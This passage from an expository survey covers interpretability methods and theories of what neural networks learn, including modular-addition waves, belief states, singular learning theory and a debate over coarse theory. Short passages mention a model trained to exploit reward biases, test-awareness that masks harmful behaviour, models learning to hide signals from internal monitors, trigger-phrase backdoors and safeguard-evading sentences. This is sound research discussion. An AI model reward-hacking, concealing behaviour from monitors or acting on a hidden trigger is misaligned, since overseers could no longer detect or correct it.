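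They also tested whether a sparse model could help explain an existing dense one, by training the two together with maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

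### Decomposing the weights

Activations are the results of a computation that the weights and nonlinear functions carry out. Some researchers therefore divide an existing model's weights into simpler parts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) states the two main requirements: the parts must add up to the original weights, and as few of them as possible should be needed for any one input.

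Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, were the first to apply this approach to a full language model. Their model has four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each of its 24 internal weight matrices as a sum

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ.

Each piece measures how strongly the incoming activations point along V_c and outputs U_c scaled by that amount. A separate network estimates how necessary each piece is for every token. Training rewards a decomposition in which few pieces are necessary and removing any combination of the unnecessary ones doesn't change the output.

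The phrase "any combination" matters because two pieces might have opposite effects, so that removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing only one changes it. A decomposition could also work like a lookup table, with a separate piece for every training text. It would pass the test if all the pieces for other texts were removed at once, but fail if only some were removed. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore tested random combinations and also searched for the most damaging ones.

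The finished decomposition had about 10,000 pieces in use, with an average of 205 needed at each token. The table shows how well the model worked with different selections of these pieces. The last column gives the share of pretraining the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Pieces kept | Loss | Equivalent share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
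| Necessary pieces and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with any estimated necessity | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with necessity above one half | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The necessary pieces alone give a loss of 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the original model. Because loss falls slowly late in training, this small gap means that the reduced model is no better than the original was about an eighth of the way through pretraining. The result still compares well with the sparse autoencoder for GPT-4, which recovered the equivalent of 10% of pretraining while replacing only one layer, though the two models are too different for a strict comparison.

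Many of the pieces have recognisable roles. Some span several attention heads and together pass on information about the previous token, and one pair detects the word "it" followed by a form of "to be". Bushnaq and colleagues changed which emoticons the model predicted by editing a single piece. But some combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces matter a great deal. In a search for damaging combinations, the divergence between the altered and original predictions rose from 0.83 after 20 steps to 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition should survive every such search, since small random effects can add up, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

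The researchers also acknowledge that they have not explained how the parts interact at the neurons' nonlinear functions. They traced only a few behaviours, including choosing between "his" and "her" and closing brackets. Their list of parts is promising, but they lack a complete account of how the parts work together, even in a model with 67 million parameters.

### Foundational gaps

Many of the difficulties recur from method to method. In a 2025 review, Lee Sharkey and colleagues sorted the field's open problems into three groups: the methods themselves, their use for particular goals, and social and political questions. The first group includes the limitations of sparse autoencoders and related techniques. At the end of 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed problems of evaluation, incompleteness, scale and generalisation, along with the question of when researchers need a mechanistic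 explanation at all.

The most basic problem is that researchers have not agreed on how to divide a network into parts. Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and weight decompositions divide the same model differently, and each optimizes a different measure of simplicity. Even once the parts are fixed, a behaviour may have more than one explanation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) cites studies in which several distinct circuits account for the same behaviour. This resembles the dispute over the Clock and the Pizza, but in a language model researchers have no known formula against which to check the competing explanations.

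No one can yet give a meaningful percentage for how much of a language model has been explained. The quarter that Lindsey and colleagues report is a share of prompts, and the 11.8% in the table measures performance. A model might keep most of its performance with parts that nobody understands, or lose most of it when researchers keep only the parts they understand.

### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

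Researchers disagree about whether to try to close these gaps. The goal of ambitious interpretability is to understand completely how a network works. Pragmatic interpretability starts with a practical task, such as detecting a dangerous behaviour, and uses whatever information from inside the model helps with it.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by one of the researchers on OpenAI's sparse transformers, compares full understanding to using a debugger instead of guessing from a program's printed output. If researchers know why a safety method works, they are more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of model. The essay acknowledges that every existing method scores zero on the strongest available tests, but reports progress on weaker ones. A 2022 explanation of how a model picks out the indirect object of a sentence involved more than two dozen whole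 attention heads and left out the feed-forward layers. The sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, though the comparison favours them because they were trained to be simple.

In the discussion of the essay, one critic replied that full understanding is probably unattainable, because language models absorb more of the world's detail than any person could hold in mind. Even answering one narrow question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. Models also contain components that compensate when researchers remove others, which makes experiments misleading. The critic added that the goal of only giving better-supported answers to particular questions is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic goal.

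Good evidence supports the pragmatic case, since partial knowledge is often enough. When Anthropic used the Jacobian lens on a model it had deliberately trained to exploit biases in its reward system, the words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the internal representations. In another experiment, removing representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional", which seemed to mark the situation as a test, led to harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. Neither result required an explanation of the rest of the model. A monitor needs only a signal that reliably accompanies the behaviour it is meant to detect.

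Partial knowledge is much weaker evidence that something is absent. Lindsey and colleagues write that finding no problem in a model with their method would be only modest evidence of safety, because there is a significant chance that they would have missed one. In the same discussion, a supporter of the ambitious approach added that training a model to avoid setting off an internal monitor may teach it to hide the signal instead of changing the behaviour. The pragmatic approach is therefore better suited to finding particular problems than to certifying that a model has none.

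Both camps study models that already exist. The essay expresses the hope that the same motifs will recur across networks, so that understanding a small model would speed up work on the next. There are signs of this, since other groups have reproduced findings on open models, and sparse and dense transformers make the same bracket-counting error. But nobody has a rule for predicting which motifs will recur. A developer can use a scaling law to estimate a larger model's loss before training it. To learn whether that model uses Texas as an intermediate step in getting from Dallas to Austin, researchers have to train it first and then repeat the tracing, usually with a new transcoder and millions of new features to label.

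## Theories that predict which computation a network learns

A few theories try to predict, before training, the kind of structure that researchers look for with circuit tracing after training. They start from a description of the data and derive which variables a network will represent or which patterns its weights will form. The most detailed theories cover algebraic tasks such as modular addition. There, a "feature" is a pattern in the weights of a hidden neuron, such as a wave over the numbers 0 to 112.

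### Fourier features from the largest margin

Networks that add modulo 113 represent numbers as waves, although a lookup table would fit the training data just as well. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) derive the wave representation from maximizing the margin, the score of the right answer minus the highest score of a wrong one. Larger weights raise the margin, so they compare networks whose weights have the same total size. An earlier theorem by Colin Wei and colleagues shows that, as a penalty on large weights approaches zero, the networks that minimise the penalised loss approach the largest possible margin on the question where their margin is smallest.

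The network has one hidden layer and squares each neuron's input. A neuron with weights u, v and w adds (uₐ + v_b)²w_c to the score of candidate c. Averaged over all pairs of numbers modulo p, the neuron gives the right answer a lead over the average wrong answer of

2/((p − 1)p²) · Σⱼ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j),

where û(j) is the strength of the wave of frequency j in u, and the sum leaves out j = 0. Each term multiplies three strengths, but the limit on the weights applies to the sum of their squares. If a neuron divides its budget equally among K frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of √K and each product by K√K. There are K products, so the total falls by √K. A neuron with two frequencies gets only 71% of the lead that a neuron with one frequency gets. The best neurons therefore use a single frequency, and their weights are cosines.

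The network as a whole still needs several frequencies. Using every frequency equally gives all wrong candidates the same low score, as in the modulo-7 example. Morwani and colleagues prove that among networks with at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons (448 for p = 113), every network with the largest margin uses all the frequencies, and each of its neurons uses only one.

In tests of the theorem on addition modulo 71, with the penalty that the proof requires, the margin approached its predicted maximum and almost all of each neuron's power was at one frequency. In a ReLU network with ordinary weight decay, the share of power at one frequency was closer to 90%.

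The second half of the theorem does not hold for the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which used five of its 56 frequencies. This does not contradict the theorem, because the transformer has attention, ReLU neurons and a different penalty. The theorem also assumes that the network trains on every pair, so it does not explain why training on 30% of them is enough.

### The order in which features appear

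The margin argument describes only the end of training. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes the training up to that point for two-layer networks that start with very small weights. Their loss often stays flat, drops suddenly and then flattens again. At any moment a few active neurons produce nearly all of the output, while the rest are dormant, with weights close to zero.

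A dormant neuron's utility U measures how well its output matches the error that the active neurons leave. Training first turns the neuron towards a direction of high utility and then makes it grow. For modular addition with squared activations, the length r of its weight vector follows

dr/dt = 3Ur²

in suitable units of time. Suppose two neurons start at r = 0.01 and one has eight times the utility of the other. When that neuron reaches r = 1, the other has grown only to about 0.0114. This is why features appear one at a time. After each one, the active neurons settle, the remaining error changes, and the dormant neurons start to align with what is still missing.

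To give the frequencies different utilities, Kunin and colleagues encoded each number a as a fixed template shifted by a places. The highest utility at a frequency is proportional to the cube of that frequency's strength in the template. In one test, with p = 20, the template combined waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The theory predicts that the network learns the waves in that order, with the loss falling to 24% of its initial value, then 5%, then zero. Training closely followed these predictions.

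Most experiments instead use one-hot inputs, which have a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere. These inputs contain every frequency at equal strength, so the theory predicts waves whose frequencies depend on the random initial weights. This agrees with what Nanda and colleagues saw when they changed only the random seed.

The approximation is fully proven only for a much simpler kind of linear network. For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues also assume that a group of neurons with the same frequency becomes active at the same time. They acknowledge that real loss curves often have no visible steps.

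*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to sequences of k elements from any finite group. A group is a set of reversible operations that can be combined, such as the rotations and reflections of a triangle, for which the order of combination matters. Irreducible representations, the smallest sets of matrices that multiply in the same way as the operations combine, take the place of waves. The network learns these representations one at a time, and for one-hot inputs it favours those with small matrices. A representation with 1 × 1 matrices scores 1.4 times as high as a comparable one with 2 × 2 matrices when k = 2, and about 23 times as high when k = 10.

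The width a two-layer network needs generally grows exponentially with the sequence length k. For addition modulo 113, 336 neurons are enough to guarantee an exact solution for two numbers, but the guarantee for ten numbers requires 315,392. A recurrent network, which reads one element at a time, can solve the task with a width that does not depend on k. A deep network can combine neighbouring elements in pairs and finish in about log₂ k layers. Marchetti and colleagues constructed both solutions by hand. They do not prove that gradient descent finds either, although some recurrent networks they trained partly had the predicted structure.

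### When waves replace memorisation

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, addresses the delay before a network generalises. At first the output layer memorises the training pairs by combining the outputs of random hidden neurons. With weight decay, it never fits them perfectly, and the small remaining error sends a useful gradient back to the hidden layer. Each hidden neuron then climbs its own energy function,

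E(w) = ½ |Ỹᵀσ(Xw)|²,

where X contains the inputs, σ is the activation function and Ỹ contains the labels minus their average. The energy is high when the neuron's output helps to tell the answers apart. For addition with an odd modulus M and squared activations, Tian proves that every local maximum is a wave of a single frequency. All the maxima have the same height, so here too the initial weights decide which frequency a neuron learns. Later, neurons with similar outputs push each other apart, and the gradient shifts to frequencies that are still missing.

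These maxima remain on a random sample of the M² pairs if the sample contains at least a constant multiple of M log M pairs. The share of pairs that a network needs therefore falls as (log M)/M. If the modulus grows from 113 to 1,130, the share falls by a factor of about 6.7. Experiments with prime moduli, composite moduli and products of groups followed this trend.

Near the boundary, waves and memorising solutions can both be local maxima. Networks trained with the Adam optimiser on 20% of the pairs, with a modulus of 127, learned waves at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but a memorising solution at 0.005. The learning rate can therefore affect what a network learns as well as how fast it learns. Tian's main theorems cover two-layer networks, and Tian only sketches the extension to deeper ones.

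### Mean-field theory and the tangent kernel

In a comment on *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob writes that mean-field theory recovers the right algorithm for modular addition but the neural tangent kernel does not. Both claims have published support, though the first has less than it may seem to.

The kernel fails because of a symmetry. With one-hot inputs, the tangent kernel of a very wide fully connected network depends only on how many numbers two inputs share in the same position. Its score for each possible answer to an unseen pair (a, b) is therefore the sum of a term that depends on a and a term that depends on b. Such a sum can only rule answers out. If the training set contains 3 + 5 = 8, for example, then 8 cannot also be the answer to 3 + 6. Training on 30% of the pairs modulo 113 still leaves about half of the possible answers. *Why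 Do You Grok?* (2024) proves more generally that, in the kernel regime, a model that treats all the numbers alike needs a fixed fraction of all possible pairs, however large the modulus is.

For the other half, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, analyse networks that train with added noise until the distribution of their weights stops changing. In the mean-field limit, the neurons become independent draws from one distribution. Let r be the squared strength of a wave in a neuron's input weights. Up to constants, the negative logarithm of its probability is

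S(r) = P(r − κr² + γr³),

where P is the modulus and κ measures how much the wave helps to reduce the remaining error. When κ is small, the lowest point is r = 0 and the neuron has no wave. When κ² reaches 4γ, a second minimum at r = 1/√γ becomes equally deep, and some neurons switch to a wave. The change resembles the condensation of vapour, with droplets appearing before all of it turns to liquid. For a modulus of 401, Rubin and colleagues calculate that the first waves appear when the noise variance falls to about 0.227, and that neurons without waves become very rare below 0.175.

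The published theory includes the r³ term because it keeps the frequencies independent, but the term is not ordinary weight decay. A more natural penalty gave qualitatively similar results. The theory's approximation also removes the difference between training and test error, so the theory recovers the waves but does not explain how a network generalises to pairs it has not seen.

Vaintrob also describes a much broader result from unpublished work with Kaarel Hänni. The result is that, under Bayesian learning, mean-field networks can learn any mechanism that fits in a small circuit, and the number of examples they need grows only polynomially. It does not yet apply to gradient descent, and Vaintrob notes that the network may arrive at a different mechanism.

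### Belief-state geometry

Algebraic tasks have one right answer, but a language model has to predict an uncertain next token. In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues used the theory of optimal prediction to work out in advance how a transformer would arrange its activations on a task with this uncertainty. They generated data with hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. The best possible predictor has access only to the tokens, so it keeps a probability for each hidden state, together called a belief, and updates the belief with Bayes' rule.

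Consider a source with two states, A and B. It emits a 1 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and otherwise a 0. After each token it switches state with probability 0.1. Let b be the predictor's probability that the source is in state A. After a 1, Bayes' rule gives

b₁ = 0.8b / (0.8b + 0.2(1 − b)),

and allowing for a possible switch gives the new belief, 0.9b₁ + 0.1(1 − b₁). After a 0, the numbers 0.8 and 0.2 change places in the formula for b₁.

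| Tokens so far | Belief in state A | Probability that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.644 |
| 1, 1 | 0.835 | 0.701 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.547 | 0.528 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.772 | 0.663 |

The last two sequences contain the same tokens in a different order but lead to different beliefs, because recent tokens are more informative about the current state.

A belief about two states is a point on a line, and a belief about three is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. For one three-state process, the beliefs that can occur form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues predicted that a linear map from the residual stream of a trained transformer would reproduce this fractal. They trained a small transformer on the tokens alone, fitted the map, and found the fractal, which formed gradually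 during training.

In the two-state example, the next-token probabilities determine the belief, so the network might represent the belief only because it has to represent those probabilities. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process in which different beliefs can give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens. The transformer still kept these beliefs distinct, which means it had stored information about tokens beyond the next one, although recovering the beliefs required activations from several layers.

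This prediction is fine-grained. Suppose a source emits the tokens 0, 1 and 2, and that 1 and 2 give the same evidence about its hidden state while 0 gives different evidence. The network should then represent the same belief for two texts that differ only in having a 2 in place of a 1. If we swap 0 and 2 throughout the data, the entropy and the achievable loss stay the same, but the theory now predicts that 0 and 1 are interchangeable. The theory identifies the belief as an intermediate variable, but not the steps that compute it. The network need not update the belief one token at a time, as Bayes' rule does, because attention processes all the earlier tokens in parallel.

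Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues studied this mismatch in 2025. They modified the equations for optimal prediction to fit the limits of a single attention layer, then used them to derive the attention pattern and the geometry of the intermediate activations. Measurements matched these predictions, and later layers brought the representation closer to the full belief. Also in 2025, Paul Riechers and colleagues extended the theory to processes that require infinitely many ordinary hidden states but have a compact description in the mathematics of quantum states. Transformers and recurrent networks both represented the compact version.

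A practical problem is that a joint belief about several things needs many dimensions. If a source consists of five independent parts with three states each, the joint belief has 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 10 in total. In 2026, Shai and colleagues reported that transformers learn the separate beliefs and represent each part in its own perpendicular subspace. Early in training, the transformers tended to separate the parts even when they were not quite independent and separating them made predictions worse. This tendency gives some reason to hope that the theory can apply to richer data, but in all these experiments the researchers had built the source themselves.

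### Hierarchical data

Sentences and images have parts that are made of smaller parts. Francesco Cagnetta, Leonardo Petrini and colleagues introduced the random hierarchy model in 2023 to study how networks learn such data. Each of n_c classes can produce m different strings of s symbols. Each symbol can produce m different strings of s lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels. The network receives only the lowest-level string, which has length d = sᴸ, and must predict the class. The strings that each class or symbol can produce are chosen at random, but no two classes or symbols can produce the same string, so the input always determines the class.

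The strings that one symbol can produce are synonyms, because swapping one for another never changes the class. A deep network can learn to replace each group of synonyms with one internal code, then do the same one level up. It can find the groups because synonyms have the same correlation with the class.

A signal-to-noise calculation gives the number of examples this takes. Each level of random rules weakens the correlation by a factor of about √m. With v symbols at each level, the relative strength of the correlation between a bottom-level string and a class is about √v · m^(−(L−1)/2). There are vm possible strings at each position, so P training examples contain about P/(n_c v m) cases of a given string with a given class. The relative sampling noise is one over the square root of that number. The signal exceeds the noise when P is larger than about

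P* = n_c mᴸ.

Since L is the base-s logarithm of d, P* is a power of the input length. A shallow network cannot build the codes level by level, and the number of examples it needs grows with the number of possible inputs, which is exponential in d. The difference is already large with eight classes, eight symbols, m = 8 and s = 2.

| Levels | Input length | P* for a deep network | Possible inputs |
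|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4,096 | about 17 million |
| 4 | 16 | 32,768 | about 280 trillion |

In experiments with many choices of m, L and n_c, the test error of deep convolutional networks fell at close to P* training examples. At about the same point, their hidden layers stopped responding to exchanges of synonyms. The second finding matters more here because P* is coarse and has the same value for any two sets of random rules with the same m, L and n_c. The groups of synonyms differ between the two sets, and the theory predicts that each network will represent the groups in the rules it was trained on.

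The model leaves out much of what makes language hard. Every input has a tree of the same shape, and no string is ambiguous, whereas an English word can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. The model also does not specify which neurons represent a group or how they combine their inputs.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, makes no such assumption about the structure of the data. It aims to predict which of the many weight settings that fit the data a learner will favour. Several researchers see it as the best foundation for a theory of learned algorithms. *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* argues that a useful theory will probably build on it, and *Deep learning as program synthesis* suggests it could help make precise the idea that networks search for simple programs.

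The central quantity is the learning coefficient λ. Near a solution, the volume of weights with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε approaches zero, so a small λ means that many nearby settings work almost as well. With ε = 0.0001, these weights span an interval of length 0.02 for a loss of w², where λ is ½, and 0.2 for a loss of w⁴, where λ is ¼.

In a classical statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters. It can be much smaller in a neural network, because different weights can compute the same function. In this sense, λ measures how many parameters effectively matter. For example, suppose a network with weights a and b computes abx, and the correct output is always zero. The loss is proportional to a²b², which is zero whenever either weight is zero, and λ is ½ instead of the 1 it would be in a classical model with two parameters.

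A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every weight setting instead of choosing one. For n examples, the probability of a region around a solution is about e^(−F), where the free energy is

F ≈ nL + λ ln n.

Here L is the training loss per example at the solution. The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalises complexity. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but a learning coefficient higher by 10. The learner favours the complex solution only when 0.01n exceeds 10 ln n, which happens above about 9,100 examples. So the theory predicts sudden switches from simple to complex solutions as the number of examples grows.

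Researchers estimate λ for real networks by sampling weights near their trained values and measuring how much the loss rises. In 2024, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked this estimate while training a two-layer language model that had attention heads but no feed-forward layers. Changes in the estimate divided training into stages. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow each other, then learned common longer phrases, and then formed an induction circuit, in which one head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. George Wang and colleagues then made the estimate for one head at a time by varying only that head's weights, and the way it changed over training distinguished heads with different roles.

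These experiments detect circuits while they form, but do not predict them. A 2026 experiment by Wang and Daniel Murfet comes closer to prediction. They trained a network to judge whether brackets were balanced, and at least two algorithms answered all the training questions correctly. They could influence which algorithm the network learned by choosing training data according to its effect on each algorithm's learning coefficient, but they had to know the candidate algorithms beforehand.

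### The dispute over singular learning theory

The discussion of *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* includes an argument about whether the theory explains generalisation. One objection is that its theorems describe Bayesian learning, whereas networks train by gradient descent, which follows a single path and may never reach the most probable region. A commenter adds that even for Bayesian learning, the theory shows only that some solutions are strongly favoured, not why those are good.

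A defender of the theory concedes most of this. The defender says the theory shows that very large models need not generalise badly, which would have saved theorists years of confusion, but does not explain why they generalise well. They also expect the Bayesian probabilities of regions to determine, to a significant degree, where gradient descent tends to go, but this has not yet been shown.

The other main objection is that the free-energy formula is an expansion for a large number of examples, n, and its two terms dominate only when n is large enough. A critic calls this the opposite of the usual situation in deep learning, where networks have more parameters than examples. The defender replies that the theory is about how a finite sample differs from the average over all possible data, that physicists successfully use similar expansions far from the limit, and that Watanabe's textbooks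 contain examples in which the effects appear at ordinary sample sizes. The formula's accuracy for a particular network has to be tested by experiment.

The critic accepts that the objection is not decisive, but guesses that networks usually begin to generalise before the two leading terms outweigh the rest. If so, the learning coefficient would not select the right solution. The critic also doubts that the weights for one function lie in a single small region, or that the estimates used in practice are close to the true λ. The critic and Vaintrob are working on a different generalisation result, also unpublished, that does not use local geometry.

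The objections weaken the theory as an explanation of generalisation more than they weaken λ as a measurement. An estimate of λ that reliably changes when a circuit forms is useful even if it differs from Watanabe's coefficient. But if it does differ, it is an empirical indicator, and the free-energy formula gives much less support for predictions based on it.

### Why natural language is harder

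The successful predictions all depend on knowing the structure of the data. Morwani, Kunin, Marchetti and Tian start from a group, whose waves or representations can be derived mathematically without reference to a network. Shai and colleagues can calculate the fractal because they specified the hidden process themselves, and the random hierarchy model specifies its rules in advance. Singular learning theory doesn't require this knowledge, but without it the theory can only compare solutions that someone has already found.

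Nobody has a comparable description of natural language. Simon and colleagues write that real data distributions "have defied simple characterization", even though researchers can inspect every training example. In their work on scaling laws, Cagnetta and colleagues used two summary statistics of the text instead of a full description. These statistics were enough to predict a scaling exponent, but not which computation a network learns.

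Marchetti and colleagues propose making the artificial data richer by moving from groups to systems with irreversible steps, such as resets, and then to formal grammars, whose rules can be recursive. They leave open how far their method will extend to such data.

Knowing the data would not always be enough to predict the computation. The theories of modular addition predict waves, but they cover networks without attention, so they do not predict whether a transformer will learn the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. For language, researchers do not know enough about the data to begin with. To predict that a model would get from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, a researcher using belief states would first have to specify a source of text in which the U.S. state is a hidden variable. This would require already guessing the intermediate step that circuit tracing was needed to find.

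## The dispute over whether coarse theory leads to explanations

Theories that predict what computation a network will learn have worked only on data whose structure researchers already knew. Researchers still disagree about whether a theory of aggregate quantities can help extend them to ordinary models. Most of the argument took place in 2026, in a paper by fourteen theorists and the online discussions that followed.

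### The case for a physics of learning

Simon and thirteen colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging and that it will be a kind of mechanics, the branch of physics that studies motion. Just as forces move an object through space, gradients move a network's weights through the space of possible weights until they settle near a minimum of the loss. Physicists describe large numbers of particles with summary statistics instead of individual paths, and the theorists want to treat training the same way.

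The coarseness is therefore deliberate. The paper lists seven goals for the theory, which should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. "Comprehensive" means covering training, internal representations and final weights together, but not describing everything, since a theory that detailed would be of little use. "Humble" means being explicit about where the theory fails. Simon and colleagues expect it to fail for many small or handcrafted systems, and accept this in exchange for a simple account of large ones. This limit is awkward because the networks whose algorithms researchers know best, such as the one that adds modulo 113, are small.

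The contrast between physics and biology predates the paper. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning [rough note]* (2021) observes that analogies with physics often encourage researchers to zoom out, while analogies with biology suggest looking closely at a network's internal structure. Simon and colleagues give the two approaches different jobs. In interpretability, the biology, researchers find features and circuits and work out what they mean, relying largely on human judgement. Learning mechanics, the physics, would be quantitative but "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own". Meaningful functions are hard to express in mathematics. Nobody can write down a formula that tells dogs from cats by their pixels, for example, so engineers train networks to do it.

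In *learning mechanics*, an interview by Imbue, an AI company that funds this research, Simon defends lower-level theory by comparing it to physics. He says that explaining thought from quantum physics alone would be very difficult, but that explaining why neurons fire would be impossible without atomic physics.

Simon and colleagues think that theory can help interpretability in two ways. It can examine assumptions that interpretability researchers usually take for granted:

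- features correspond to directions in the space of activations;
- a feature or circuit is located in particular parts of the model;
- each feature or circuit matters for only a small share of inputs;
- complex computations are built from simpler, modular ones.

A theory of training might show when these assumptions hold, which would matter in practice. For example, a sparse autoencoder describes activations as sums of a few directions, so it can misrepresent anything a network stores in another form.

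Theory might also explain how mechanisms form. Simon and colleagues hope it can do for trained networks what evolutionary theory does for anatomy, which makes more sense once one knows the process that produced it. This comparison is more ambitious than the one with physics. Still, natural selection helps explain why bats and dolphins both developed echolocation, but biologists had to study the animals to learn how it works. A theory of training could likewise explain why induction circuits tend to form, and researchers would still have to look for them in each model.

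### The review and the partial retraction

In *Quick Paper Review*, a writer who posts as LawrenceC calls the paper a manifesto for one research agenda. LawrenceC finds the argument that there will be some theory stronger than the argument that it will be broad or useful, and says the field has mostly explained phenomena that experimenters had already found.

The more serious objection is that the goals of learning mechanics are too modest. According to *Quick Paper Review*, it offers "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network", let alone a rigorous way to audit one. LawrenceC concludes that even if the programme achieved all its goals, the result would fall short of a scientific theory of deep learning.

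The objection applies, for example, when an auditor wants to know whether a language model inserts a security flaw into code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. If the phrase is rare, models with and without this behaviour can have almost the same final loss, best learning rate and sharpness at every training step, so being able to predict these quantities would not help the auditor.

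A commenter made a similar point in the discussion of *Interpretability through two lenses*, an essay from August 2025. The essay argues that the search for circuits adds to the complexity it is meant to reduce, because researchers must train extra networks and then interpret millions of features. Its author hopes instead for something like a second law of thermodynamics for language models. The commenter replied that alignment failures are often narrow. If a single rhyming sentence can get past a model's safeguards, a method that averages millions of parameters into one number is "by construction, blind to the event we need to prevent". The author answered that a law can guide research without being precise or practical, as the impossibility of perpetual motion does. That is true, and such a law could prevent much wasted effort, but it would not identify the sentence that gets past the safeguards.

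LawrenceC's description of the programme is too strong in one respect, because the programme includes some work on mechanisms. Simon and colleagues count the derivations of Fourier features for modular addition as evidence, and one of their ten open problems is how to define features, circuits and mechanisms precisely. The objection is still fair for particular networks, since these derivations predict the ingredients of an algorithm for a whole class of networks but not which frequencies a given transformer will use.

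A few days later LawrenceC published *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. LawrenceC had thought of μP as the work of one brilliant individual, Greg Yang, and had overlooked the earlier research on signal propagation. This was probably because that research and the work on training in the mean-field limit were both called "mean-field theory", and LawrenceC had read only the second. Together, they form a tradition in which results build on one another and experiments have confirmed predictions. LawrenceC now plans to recommend this work to mathematically minded newcomers before computation in superposition and singular learning theory.

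The retraction leaves much of the criticism in place, including the objection about particular algorithms. LawrenceC still sees no established theory of why networks trained by SGD generalise, why particular architectures work or which features a network learns, and thinks that the mean-field work does not address the puzzles raised by the random-label experiments. When a reader remarked that μP seemed unlikely to lead to deep understanding relevant to safety, LawrenceC agreed, and said that μP mattered as evidence against the claim that theory has no successes. The retraction therefore improves coarse theory's record at predicting coarse quantities, but gives no new reason to think that such predictions lead to explanations of what networks compute.

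### Data or the learner

A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* drew a different lesson from deep learning theory's failure to explain much about frontier language models. The commenter considers the theory fairly impressive, and reasons that if it were crude, nobody could tell whether the missing complexity lay in the learning process or in the data. Since the theory is sophisticated and still has trouble with these models, the commenter suspects that the complexity lies in the data.

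The comment describes most of the field's successes as "pretty coarse results more to do with signal processing than with structured computation". Its example is the parallel between the edge of chaos and the balance of firing in brains. A deep network needs such a balance whatever it computes. The commenter still finds such results illuminating, because they confirm that every network must manage a trade-off between signal and noise. A good theory of learning also helps distinguish complexity that comes from the training process from complexity that has other sources.

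The commenter illustrates what a theory of data would have to do by comparing the tasks of writing Ruby code, writing Python code and designing a jet turbine. The two programming tasks are obviously more alike, but it is unclear what principled calculation would reveal this to a researcher who had only a black-box loss function for each task. This matters for fine-tuning, which relies on structure that the new task shares with the pretraining data. Without a description of that structure, it is hard to test the claim that fine-tuning selects parts of a world model the network already has.

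LawrenceC first replies that the random-label experiments had already shown in 2016 that an explanation of generalisation must refer to what the network is trained to learn, so ten more years of mathematics were not needed to establish it. LawrenceC also disputes the commenter's use of the "no free lunch" theorems, which show, roughly, that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible tasks. Success therefore requires a match between the data and the learner's inductive bias (its tendency to prefer some solutions over others), so no amount of data is enough without a suitable learner.

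The results on modular arithmetic support this part of the reply. A theory would have to cover both the data, to explain why some networks add and others multiply, and the learner, to explain why some use the Clock and others the Pizza.

LawrenceC adds that simple models have been more productive than sophisticated ones. Toy models of superposition need far less mathematics than Tensor Programs, yet they led to sparse autoencoders, and at least one frontier laboratory uses variants of these in production. This is good evidence that such work is useful but weaker evidence that it explains networks, given the doubts about whether networks use the directions that sparse autoencoders find. LawrenceC also asks two questions that nobody in the exchange fully answered: why a theory of data should be more useful in practice than the theory of learning has been, and why anyone should expect an adequate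 explanation to exist.

The leaders of the programme largely agree with the commenter about the importance of data. Simon and colleagues say that the field needs both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how networks learn it. They ask which small set of statistics might determine what a model learns from natural data. Kunin told Imbue that data is probably the most important part of the problem, and that theorists have sometimes left it until last, treating it as merely pairs of inputs and outputs. Simon said that a transformer can be described in fairly few lines of code, so theorists should simplify the model as far as they can while it still learns features, then study how it responds to arbitrary data.

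### The comparison with the sun

The longest exchange concerned how much to expect from an unfinished science. In a comment on *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, another of LawrenceC's essays, Dmitry Vaintrob imagines people who fear that the sun will destroy the earth but have only physics from before the Second World War. They can derive part of the sun's spectrum by treating it as an idealised glowing body. They have noticed that atoms emit light only at certain wavelengths, but don't fully understand why. They can solve the hydrogen atom almost exactly, but few larger ones. They know the Newtonian and relativistic limits, but can observe little beyond the light that matter emits and absorbs.

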